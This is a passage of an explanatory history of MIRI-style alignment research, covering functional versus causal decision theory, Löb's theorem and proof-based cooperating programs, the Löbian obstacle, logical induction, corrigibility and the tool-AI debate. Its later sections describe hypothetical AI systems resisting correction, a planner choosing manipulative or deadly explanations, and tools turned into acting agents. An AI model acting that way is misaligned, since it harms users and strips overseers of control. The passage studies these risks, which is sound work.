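Soares had more success with "Cheating Death in Damascus", which he wrote with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein. It appeared in 2020 in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's leading journals. In the story behind the title, Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting for you there. A causal agent that leans towards Aleppo takes this as a sign that Death will be there, so it starts to prefer Damascus. The same reasoning then makes it prefer Aleppo again. A functional agent accepts that Death will be wherever it goes, so it doesn't make the journey.

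Ahmed had added an option to this story. For a small fee, you can buy a coin whose toss Death cannot predict, and let it choose the city. The coin gives you a 50% chance of surviving, and choosing for yourself gives you almost none. A causal agent who is evenly torn between the cities thinks it already has a 50% chance without the coin, so it refuses to pay. Levinstein and Soares regarded cases like this as strong evidence against causal theory. Schwarz did not accept that causal theory goes wrong here.

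### Blackmail and the bomb

Schwarz's most direct objection was that functional decision theory sometimes gives terrible advice. Suppose a blackmailer who knows a secret that would ruin you demands $1, and you are certain nobody will ever blackmail you again. Schwarz thought you should obviously pay. An agent that follows functional decision theory refuses, because blackmailers who can predict this refusal would usually leave it alone.

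*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* discusses an even starker case, which the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill gave in 2019. You must choose between two transparent boxes, and taking the right one costs $100. A predictor put a bomb in the left box if it expected you to take the right one, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and you are the last person in the universe, so your choice will never influence anyone else. You can see a bomb in the left box, but an agent following functional decision theory would still take that box and die.

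Defenders evaluate the choice from before the prediction is made. Agents who always take the left box will find a bomb there about once in 10²⁴ cases, while agents who always take the right box will pay $100 every time. It's therefore better to be an agent who takes the left box, unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶ ($100 × 10²⁴). Critics agree about which kind of agent does better on average, but deny that this gives someone looking at the bomb a reason to take the left box. Neither side has found an argument that the other accepts.

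The claim that functional agents "win" has a similar problem. Schwarz pointed out that causal agents do better once the blackmail has begun or the boxes are in front of them. Functional agents do better only if the comparison includes the situations they avoid. One reader replied that if the predictor is perfect, a functional agent never receives the threat, so the cases where it loses are impossible. Schwarz answered that he had meant very reliable but fallible predictors.

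He also gave an example in which being predictable does not help you. You know that having children will make you miserable, and you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, you would probably not exist. You prefer a miserable life to none, so the theory recommends having children. An agent who follows causal decision theory in the same position has no children and lives a happier life.

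Anyone can invent a case that punishes a particular theory, as a defender of functional decision theory pointed out in a comment on a more recent attack, *Functional Decision Theory* (subtitled "Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong"). The defender repeated that functional decision theory wins on fair problems. But causal theorists don't accept that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the payoff depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't change. MIRI's definition of fairness excludes problems designed to punish an algorithm, but it doesn't settle this disagreement.

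Schwarz suggested that a designer could get most of the practical benefits without a new decision theory. An agent that follows causal decision theory will cooperate with its copy if it cares about the copy as much as itself, and will refuse to pay a blackmailer if it has enough pride. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thought that such situations almost never arise. That claim is more plausible for people than for AIs, whose developers routinely run the same model many times and test how it responds.

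### Problems without a solution

The most serious technical objection is that functional decision theory requires agents to reason from impossible suppositions. If the theory recommends one box, then "functional decision theory recommends both boxes" is a mathematical falsehood. In standard logic anything follows from such a falsehood, including both that box B is empty and that it contains a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares needed a way to draw only the sensible conclusions, and they acknowledged that they didn't have one. Schwarz added that it was unclear which of the theory's other recommendations an agent should hold fixed when it imagines changing one.

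MacAskill raised a related problem about when two machines run the same calculation. In his example, a calculator comes from a country where people write a minus sign in front of positive numbers and leave it off negative ones. Whether it does the same calculation as an ordinary calculator seems to depend on how people read the display. An agent following functional decision theory has to know which other systems share its calculation, and the physical facts alone may not determine this.

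Dai had found a different problem in 2009, in a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Two timeless AIs are about to play the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs given earlier. Each is equally likely to face the other or an AI that you submit. If you submit a causal AI, a timeless AI that cooperates expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, and one that defects expects 1, because the other timeless AI would defect too. So both cooperate, and your causal AI defects and gets 6. If you submit a timeless AI, everyone cooperates and it gets 5. Even a timeless agent would therefore submit a causal one. Yudkowsky replied that the problem was outside the class he had designed his theory for, because the payoff depended on how the agents reasoned about each other. He also suggested that the timeless AIs could discourage you from submitting a causal AI by refusing to cooperate if you did, but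 he did not know how agents should settle who gets to make such a threat first.

Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists this case among seven problems that, as far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved. Another is that agents may race to commit before their rivals do. A third is that people care especially about themselves and the present moment, while an updateless agent has no such preferences. Dai was no longer sure that updateless theory was even on the right track. He thought MIRI might have interested more philosophers if it had presented the work as new puzzles instead of an advance on existing theories. He later added that this criticism was probably unfair, because in the early days the theory had seemed to solve several problems at once.

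## The mathematics of agents that reason about themselves

In 2013 MIRI made mathematics its main line of research, and much of that work was about programs that reason about their own code or each other's. In a public account of its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) explained that it doubted more public outreach would achieve much. FHI and CSER were also expanding their own outreach, and they had the prestige of Oxford and Cambridge behind them.

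MIRI still valued strategic research, meaning work on how AI might develop and what people could do about it, but it had found good research of this kind hard to buy. Few people had the right knowledge, and newcomers struggled to catch up because nobody had clearly written up most of the earlier analysis. The work also relied on assumptions that many academics did not share. A mathematician, however, could work on a clearly stated problem without accepting any of MIRI's views about AI.

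Some problems in Friendly AI could not yet be stated precisely enough to treat mathematically. MIRI called these "philosophy problems" and gave the example of extrapolating human values. It hoped to make them mathematical over time, as Claude Shannon had done with the idea of information in 1948.

The new strategy relied on small workshops. The trial week in November 2012, with four participants, had gone better than MIRI expected, and 12 people attended a second workshop in April 2013. MIRI planned more for four to eight people, at about $5,000 per workshop. It was short of money for salaries, and workshops were a cheap way to find out which people and formats produced results. MIRI reported, as a sign that mathematics could attract academics, that the Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on a draft within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog. His comment is evidence that the problem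 interested a leading mathematician, but not that solving it would make AI safer, which MIRI's critics doubted.

### Löb's theorem

Most of the early results depend on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem applies to formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules from which a computer could derive theorems. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a set of axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel had shown how to encode sentences and proofs as numbers, so PA can express claims about its own proofs.

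Write □φ for the claim "there is a proof of φ in PA", and PA ⊢ φ for the fact that PA proves φ. Löb's theorem is:

If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

The sentence □φ → φ means "if PA proves φ, then φ is true". Anyone who trusts PA will accept this for every φ. But according to the theorem, PA can prove □φ → φ only if it can also prove φ.

For example, let φ be "1 = 2". If PA could prove "if PA proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2", it could also prove that 1 = 2 and would be inconsistent. Since PA can disprove 1 = 2, the if-then sentence is equivalent to "PA never proves that 1 = 2", which is a way of stating that PA is consistent. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

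The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referring sentence ψ, "if PA proves this sentence, then φ". Suppose that PA proves □φ → φ.

1. If PA proves ψ, it can also check that proof, so it proves □ψ.
2. From ψ and □ψ together, PA can derive φ. So if PA proves ψ, it proves φ.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ. With the starting assumption, it proves □ψ → φ.
4. That last sentence is equivalent to ψ, so PA has now proved ψ.
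5. Since PA has proved ψ, it proves □ψ, and by step 3 it proves φ.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

In the prisoner's dilemma from the last section, the players get 5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before choosing.

A program called CliqueBot can cooperate safely in this game because it cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. If someone adds a comment to one copy, the two copies defect against each other, even though the comment has no effect on what the program does. A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it will do, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

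Barasz, Christiano and colleagues developed a better method at the April 2013 workshop and reported it in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their simplest program, FairBot, searches for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

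When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their code. Let *A* be "the first FairBot cooperates" and *B* be "the second FairBot cooperates". PA can then reason as follows:

1. □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*, because each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. So (□*A* ∧ □*B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*), where ∧ means "and".
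3. □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (□*A* ∧ □*B*), because a proof of both claims contains a proof of each.
4. So □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*).
5. By Löb's theorem, *A* ∧ *B*.

Both programs find the proof and cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show. The result depends on which proof the programs look for. If each one instead defected when it could prove that the other would defect, and cooperated otherwise, the same five steps would prove that both defect.

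The two FairBots do not need identical code. They can use different programming languages, and even different axioms, as long as both sets of axioms support the shared argument. They also form a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because a player facing FairBot gets 5 by provably cooperating and at most 1 otherwise.

FairBot's weakness is that it also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 5 when it could safely have taken 6. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with an opponent only if

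- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, but PA alone cannot prove this. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot will cooperate, so proving that FairBot defects requires the extra axiom.

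The table gives the payoff to the program named at the start of each row.

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| PrudentBot | 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" proves that no opponent can exploit PrudentBot and that PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot. It also proves that PrudentBot needs its check on how the opponent treats DefectBot, or a similar one, because among programs that decide only by what they can prove about behaviour, one that checks only how the opponent treats it can't cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot.

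In response to readers who may feel that exploiting CooperateBot is unfair, Barasz and colleagues jokingly compared it to a cold virus. A person with a cold would rather stay at home than infect anyone. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something that would put the person in hospital, but nobody feels obliged to repay it by going out and infecting their friends.

PrudentBot is not the best possible program, because no program can do as well as possible against every opponent. For example, TrollBot cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot, so any program that does well against TrollBot will do badly against DefectBot. "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" offers no weaker standard of "best" that is both achievable and interesting. It also leaves open what happens in games with several good outcomes, where the players have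 to bargain over which to choose.

They answered "In a word, no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent agents would therefore cooperate in real one-off dilemmas. The programs must be able to read each other's code with perfect reliability and may need an enormous amount of time to find the proofs. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) addressed part of this problem by extending the result to programs that can search only a limited number of proofs, but it did not make the searches short enough to be practical.

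A later alternative, the ε-grounded FairBot, avoids proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the answer. With ε = 0.1, each further level of simulation happens only 90% of the time, so the programs stop after ten levels on average instead of running forever. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) finds that such programs cooperate with ones that search for proofs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the original derivation in an appendix to show that programs can reach a cooperative equilibrium.

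### The Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem helps two programs cooperate but makes it harder for a program to trust its successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, a Google employee who attended the 2012 workshop, studied this problem in a paper that Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They called an agent "tiling" if it would approve the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. A self-improving AI would need this property to keep its goals through many rewrites.

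Suppose that an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system *T*, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same *T*. The successor will be more intelligent, so the agent can't work out in advance everything it will do. It has to rely on a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in *T* that the action is safe.
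2. If *T* proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. It can't generally establish step 2, which has the form □φ → φ, where φ is "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove step 2 only for actions that *T* can already prove safe. If it could prove step 2 for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including poisoning a city's water supply. The agent therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, a limitation known as the Löbian obstacle.

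The agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms. Let PA+2 be PA+1 with the extra axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. If an agent knows that a system is consistent, it can trust the system's proof that a program never does *X*, because if the program ever did *X*, the system could also prove that it did, and would contradict itself. An agent that uses PA+3 can therefore trust such a proof from a successor that uses PA+2. That successor can build one that uses PA+1, which can build one that uses PA. An agent that uses PA can approve only successors with even weaker axioms.

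This is a poor basis for self-improvement, because each generation is meant to be more capable than the last but has to trust less mathematics. Designers could start with PA+1,000,000, but that would only delay the problem for a fixed number of rewrites. The problem can arise even if the agent never changes its code. If it has to prove that leaving itself switched on until tomorrow is safe, tomorrow's version counts as a successor with the same axioms.

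Giving the agent more trust in its successors can also go wrong. An agent might have to press a button at some point but gain nothing by pressing it early. It reasons that it can wait, because its successor will either press the button tomorrow or ensure that a later successor does. Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

People don't have to prove that their reasoning is sound before they rely on it, and mathematicians use Peano arithmetic without a proof within it that it is consistent. An AI might likewise rely on very strong evidence instead of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noting in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. But Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve their successors.

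### A probability in place of truth

Participants in the 2012 workshop had tried to avoid the obstacle by changing the logic. The difficulty with step 2 is closely related to a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s, which shows that a language rich enough for arithmetic can't define a predicate True for which True('φ') ↔ φ holds for all its own sentences. If it could, someone could write a sentence *G* equivalent to "*G* is not true", and *G* would be true if and only if it were false.

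Logicians had usually responded by discussing the truth of a language's sentences only in a richer language, or by accepting that some sentences are neither true nor false. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a different solution in "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", which MIRI presented in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). In their logic, every sentence has a probability, and the language contains a symbol P for its own probabilities.

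An exact version of this idea fails for much the same reason as the truth predicate does. Take the sentence *G*, "the probability of *G* is less than 1". If its probability is less than 1, and the logic has exact knowledge of its own probabilities, then it gives *G* a probability of 1. If its probability is 1, the logic knows that *G* is false and gives it a probability of 0. Christiano and his co-authors therefore required only approximate self-knowledge. For all rational numbers *a* and *b*,

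if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P('φ') < *b*) = 1.

Here φ in quotation marks is the name of the sentence φ. If a sentence has a probability of 0.7, the logic assigns probability 1 to the statement that this probability is between 0.699 and 0.701, or within any narrower range with 0.7 strictly inside it. It may assign a probability below 1 to the statement that the probability is exactly 0.7.

To see how this helps, let *H* be the sentence "the probability of *H* is less than 0.3". If P(*H*) were above 0.3, the logic would assign probability 1 to that fact, which contradicts *H*, so P(*H*) would be 0. If P(*H*) were below 0.3, the logic would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is what *H* states, so P(*H*) would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so P(*H*) is exactly 0.3. The logic then assigns probability 0.3 to P(*H*) being slightly below 0.3, and 0.7 to it not being below 0.3.

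Christiano brought the basic idea to the workshop. The four participants spent most of the week proving that one version after another would not work, and found a working version a day after the workshop was due to end. When the draft appeared in March 2013, a LessWrong reader noticed that the main theorem, as worded, was trivial, and the authors corrected the wording to match what they had proved. Christiano presented the result at Harvard that October in a talk that MIRI posted as *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013).

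The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but not how to compute them, so no program could use it directly. The approximate principle describes P from outside the logic, but to trust itself, an agent would also need to believe that it reasons this way. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* later proved that if P obeys the principle, it assigns zero probability to the claim that P is coherent and also obeys an internal version of the principle, so the agent cannot hold this belief.

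*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* describes another odd consequence, which comes from the sentence *G* above. The approximate principle forces P(*G*) to be 1. The logic then assigns probability 1 to the statements that P(*G*) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and above every other ordinary fraction less than 1. But it also assigns probability 1 to *G* itself, which states that P(*G*) is less than 1. No ordinary number is less than 1 and also above every ordinary fraction less than 1. The logic therefore gives zero probability to the possibility that the whole numbers are just the familiar 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no infinitely large ones among them. One way to avoid this is to give up a standard rule about adding infinitely many probabilities.

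The workshop had found a way around Tarski's theorem but had not solved the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky acknowledged at the time that solving the obstacle would require a version of the workshop's result that a program could compute, and a demonstration that an agent could use that version to modify itself.

### The technical agenda of December 2014

On 23 December 2014 MIRI announced a technical research agenda that gathered its open problems, along with six supporting papers (*Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). In the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure the agent accepts help in fixing its mistakes. They called an AI "aligned" if it reliably pursues human interests.

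| Area | Question | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How should an agent learn about a world that contains it? | Standard theories put the agent outside its environment |
| Decision theory | What would happen if a program returned a different output? | The program can return only one output, and its copies return the same one |
| Logical uncertainty | How likely is a mathematical claim that nobody has settled? | Standard probability theory assumes that reasoners know every consequence of their beliefs |
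| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a more intelligent successor? | It can't predict all the successor's actions, and it faces the Löbian obstacle |
| Corrigibility | How can an agent be made open to correction? | Most goals give it a reason to resist |
| Value learning | How can an agent learn what people want? | Examples never cover everything that matters |

"Vingean reflection" is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict a mind more intelligent than one's own.

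In their work on world-models, Soares and Fallenstein started from an idealised learner that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, favours the simpler ones, and drops those that its observations rule out. But it only watches its environment from outside. A real AI runs on hardware that other things in the world can damage or alter, so it should consider only worlds that contain it. Nobody knew how to define that set of worlds, or which of them should count as simple.

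Another problem with world-models is keeping a goal meaningful when the agent's model changes. Suppose programmers tell an AI to produce as much diamond as possible and define diamond as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. If the AI then adopts a new theory of physics in which atoms are not basic objects, it has to work out what counts as diamond in the new theory. MIRI called this problem ontology identification, and it would be even harder for a goal such as human happiness.

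Soares and Fallenstein worried, as Yudkowsky had about Hibbard's proposal, that a value-learning AI might come to value happy faces instead of happy people. They wanted it to notice if its examples did not distinguish people from smiling puppets, and to ask its operators. They thought an intelligent AI could also work out that its operators care much more about this distinction than about whether there is a breeze.

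### Why begin with theory?

Soares and Fallenstein argued that good performance in tests was not enough, because a powerful search can find solutions its designers never imagined. In a 2002 experiment they cited, researchers used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the parts the researchers considered relevant would not have revealed this solution.

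Soares and Fallenstein compared the state of the field to computer chess before there was a theory of it. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because a chess move, unlike a step in arithmetic, does not follow necessarily from what came before it. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly, by following every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game. No computer can do this in practice, but programmers know from it what their shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar account of what an intelligent agent in the real world should approximate.

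One weakness of the comparison is that chess has exact rules and a definition of winning, while there may be no equally neat account of good reasoning in the real world. Shannon's idea also led to working programs because programmers could test their shortcuts by playing games, whereas the agenda concerned systems that people might not be able to test safely.

Soares and Fallenstein anticipated the objection that much of this work looked like general AI theory with little bearing on safety. They accepted that it could help people build intelligent systems of any kind, but thought it would help much more with aligned ones. Without it, they thought, people might build a superintelligence from methods that worked "for reasons we don't quite understand". Today's language models fit that description fairly well, although they are not superintelligent. This supports the forecast, but it also means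 that the most capable systems are very different from the proof-based agents in MIRI's models.

They also tried to choose problems that people could not safely leave to early AI systems. An AI has reason to improve its own vision or grasp of language, since these abilities help with almost any goal, but it has no such reason to make itself easier to correct. They said that all early work risks turning out to be irrelevant, and that waiting until the last minute would be worse.

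In 2016 MIRI renamed the agenda to distinguish it from a second one about machine learning. Its website now lists the supporting papers under the title *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

### Logical uncertainty and logical induction

The agenda's clearest later success was on logical uncertainty. Suppose you don't know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. You could find out by calculation alone, without new observations, but until you do, it seems sensible to give the claim a probability of 10%. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it requires a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, that follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so you would have to be as sure of the digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2.

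*Embedded Agency* (2019), a later overview of MIRI's research problems, compares probability to a set of scales with possible worlds as the weights, and logic to a tree that grows from its axioms. The tree never stops growing, so any beliefs a computer can calculate will leave out some branches. Researchers made several proposals for suitable probabilities before 2016, but none was satisfactory. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined one attractive set in 2013, but it turned out that no program could even approximate it.

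*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) solved much of the problem with an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices at which it will buy and sell. Each day, a slow process proves some more theorems, and the reasoner adjusts its prices. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trading strategy that a reasonably fast program could calculate can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

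Suppose a program returns a single number, and the reasoner prices both "it returns 0" and "it returns 1" at 70 cents. A trader can sell it one share of each for $1.40. At most one of the sentences is true, so the trader pays out no more than $1 and gains at least 40 cents. If the reasoner kept making this mistake with new programs, the trader's profits would grow without limit. A reasoner that meets the criterion must therefore learn that such claims exclude each other, even before it can run the programs.

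The same kind of argument shows that prices settle. If the price of a share kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy it at 40 and sell it at 60 each time. For digits of π too far along to calculate, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, assuming there is no quick way to predict them.

Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the criterion and proved that the criterion implies many other desirable properties, some of which concern self-trust. A logical inductor that reasons about PA comes to expect that PA will not produce a contradiction in any proof up to a given length, even if that length increases from day to day as fast as any computable function. The inductor never becomes certain that PA is consistent in general, so it doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, but it learns from experience to rely on PA for any particular calculation.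 It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

The algorithm is far too slow to use. The proofs guarantee good behaviour only in the long run, and give only poor limits on how long that might take. The algorithm also doesn't make decisions, including about which questions to think about. A shorter version of the work appeared as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).

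Progress on the rest of the agenda was slower. Functional decision theory still lacked an account of what would follow if a program returned an output other than the one it actually returns. Logical induction gave agents a way to hold beliefs about mathematics, but it did not define the set of worlds that contain a given agent or show how to identify diamonds under a new theory of physics. Research on value learning continued mostly with machine learning, where a system can learn a lot about what people want without a formal definition of it.

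The Löbian obstacle has become less important, but mainly because researchers have moved away from agents that require proof. In 2025, Demski and colleagues used several versions of updateless decision theory to sketch basic results on when agents that maximise expected utility will keep their properties over time.

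## Tool AI, oracles and agents that accept correction

A Friendly AI would act on human values without supervision, so its designers would have to describe those values, or a way of learning them, almost perfectly. Some people hoped to make the problem easier by building an AI that left more decisions to humans, and they discussed three main designs. A tool AI works out information or plans and displays them, but does not act on them. An oracle answers questions. A corrigible agent acts in the world, but does not resist when its operators correct it or shut it down.

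| Design | Planning a route | Finding a cure |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Displays several routes with their expected times | Displays possible treatments and their predicted effects |
| Oracle | Answers the question "Which route is fastest?" | Answers the question "Which drug would cure this disease?" |
| Corrigible agent | Drives the car, but stops if the passenger tells it to | Makes and tests drugs, but stops if the researchers tell it to |
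| Friendly AI | Decides whether the journey is worth making | Decides which diseases to cure, and how, from its understanding of what people value |

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell proposed tool AI, by which he meant a program with no goal of its own. People who wrote about oracles usually meant an AI with a goal, such as giving true answers, though tools and oracles look alike to the user. FHI studied how to confine question-answering systems.

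### Karnofsky's proposal

Karnofsky developed the idea in a discussion with Jaan Tallinn, who helped to found CSER the following year. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, began by telephone, with Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also on the line. They then continued by email for six weeks. Karnofsky described a "Google Maps AGI" that would:

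1. turn the user's request into a utility function.
2. predict the outcome of each possible action from a fixed set of data.
3. score each outcome with the utility function.
4. report the best action and let the user examine its likely consequences.

Karnofsky thought that existing people and computers could do every step except prediction, and that programmers might achieve that by running the human method of prediction on better hardware. The prediction step worried Tallinn, who asked what the system would do with an extremely hard question, and how its designers could be sure that it would not, for example, turn the whole planet into computers to find the answer. Karnofsky replied that computers already work through complicated formulas without interfering in the world, and that people can imagine an action without performing it.

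Karnofsky thought the system would be unsafe with some users, since a greedy user could ask it to design superweapons. But he thought friendliness research would not help, because such a user would ignore it.

Tallinn concluded that Karnofsky's view required a probability of over 99% that three things were all true. The first AGI would have to be a tool like Google Maps, its calculations would have to be free of side effects, and nobody could use it to create a more dangerous AI. Even if each had a 95% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be only about 86%. Tallinn put the combined probability below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky answered that this was not exactly his position but was close enough. He had made a similar complaint about the Singularity Institute, whose work seemed to him to matter only if AI took off suddenly and did so by rewriting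 its own code.

A year later, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) made the distinction between tools and agents one of its main objections to the institute. In his account, both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, whereas the agent carries out the action. The LessWrong thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the argument.

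Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program may misunderstand a request, but it has no reason to trick anyone, because it is not trying to make the user take a particular road. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software worked this way and that people should expect AGI to as well. Such a tool might even solve the problem of friendliness for its users.

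Karnofsky also answered some objections he had heard. Some people thought that AGI would have to rewrite its own code and would become an agent by doing so. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. Others pointed out that a tool might need to gather data, which is a kind of action. He replied that it could recommend gathering more data and leave the decision to people. He thought security measures were the remedy if someone built an agent anyway to win a race for power, because anyone that reckless would not slow down to use a theory of friendliness.

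Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft. He thought the objection was mistaken but conceded that the institute had not answered it clearly in writing.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, accepted that a tool might be the best design, but argued that building a safe one would require mostly the same research as building a safe agent. He compared Karnofsky's view to thinking that an expert in selling oranges could not help a company that sells bananas. He argued that a planning tool and an agent both need a model of the world, a way to find the user within that model, and a way to search for good plans.

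Karnofsky's outline has the program check every possible action, which even Google Maps does not do. A real planner has to skip most options, so its recommendation depends partly on how it searches. In Yudkowsky's example, Rubik's Cube, researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They had to invent new methods, and a planner that outperformed humanity on such problems would have to do the same, not just run human-style prediction on faster hardware.

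Explaining a plan can be as hard as finding it. If a chess program advises moving a pawn and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence that produces a cancer-curing protein, people may not even be able to check that the protein will fold into the right shape.

The designers could require plans to be understandable, but they would have to express that requirement mathematically. The harmless-sounding instruction "show the user the plan" might become "choose the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to the truth", and a program that follows it is choosing its words for their effect on a person. Yudkowsky repeated a LessWrong reader's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner reports that the patient will soon die whatever they do, and the patient dies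 by suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. A planner that scores explanations by how good their results are, instead of how accurate the user's beliefs become, could choose a useful lie, and one that scores them by the user's happiness could persuade the user to take drugs.

Yudkowsky also denied that the institute had been negligent in not discussing tools. He argued that tool AI had not seemed the obvious solution to I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky or John McCarthy, another founder of AI research. Kurzweil proposed merging people with machines, and the leading AI textbook discussed the risk for three and a half pages without proposing tools. Yudkowsky added that most software did not work as Karnofsky described. Computers reallocate memory without the user's permission, and cars adjust their fuel mixture without the driver's input. One reader objected that two prominent AI researchers,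 Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, did expect AI to take the form of tools.

In the comments, Karnofsky illustrated his proposal with AIXI, the mathematical model of an ideal agent. The programmers would have it print its best policy instead of following it. They would ask about the consequences, adjust the utility function until the policy looked safe, and carry out the policy by other means. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI can pursue a goal about its own sensory inputs, such as a high reward signal, but that nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world, such as curing a patient. The diamond-making AI posed the same difficulty, because its programmers could not be sure what in its model of the world counted as diamond.

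Yudkowsky made a good case that displaying a plan does not make an AI safe. He did not show that a tool would be as dangerous as an agent with the same abilities, since a person can reject a plan that a tool displays. *Tools versus agents*, a LessWrong post from the same year, gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering that comes up with two plans, to kill everyone or to cure all diseases. Anyone who saw both would know which to choose. But this protection works only if people can recognise a bad plan, and they might not recognise a harmful DNA sequence.

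### Why people turn tools into agents

Tallinn had argued in 2011 that a tool AI might not remain a tool for long. He borrowed Bostrom's distinction between oracles, genies (which grant wishes) and sovereigns (which have an open-ended mandate to act). He said a programmer could turn a Google Maps AGI into a genie or a sovereign just by adding a simple "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the best next action and carried out the answer. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably true.

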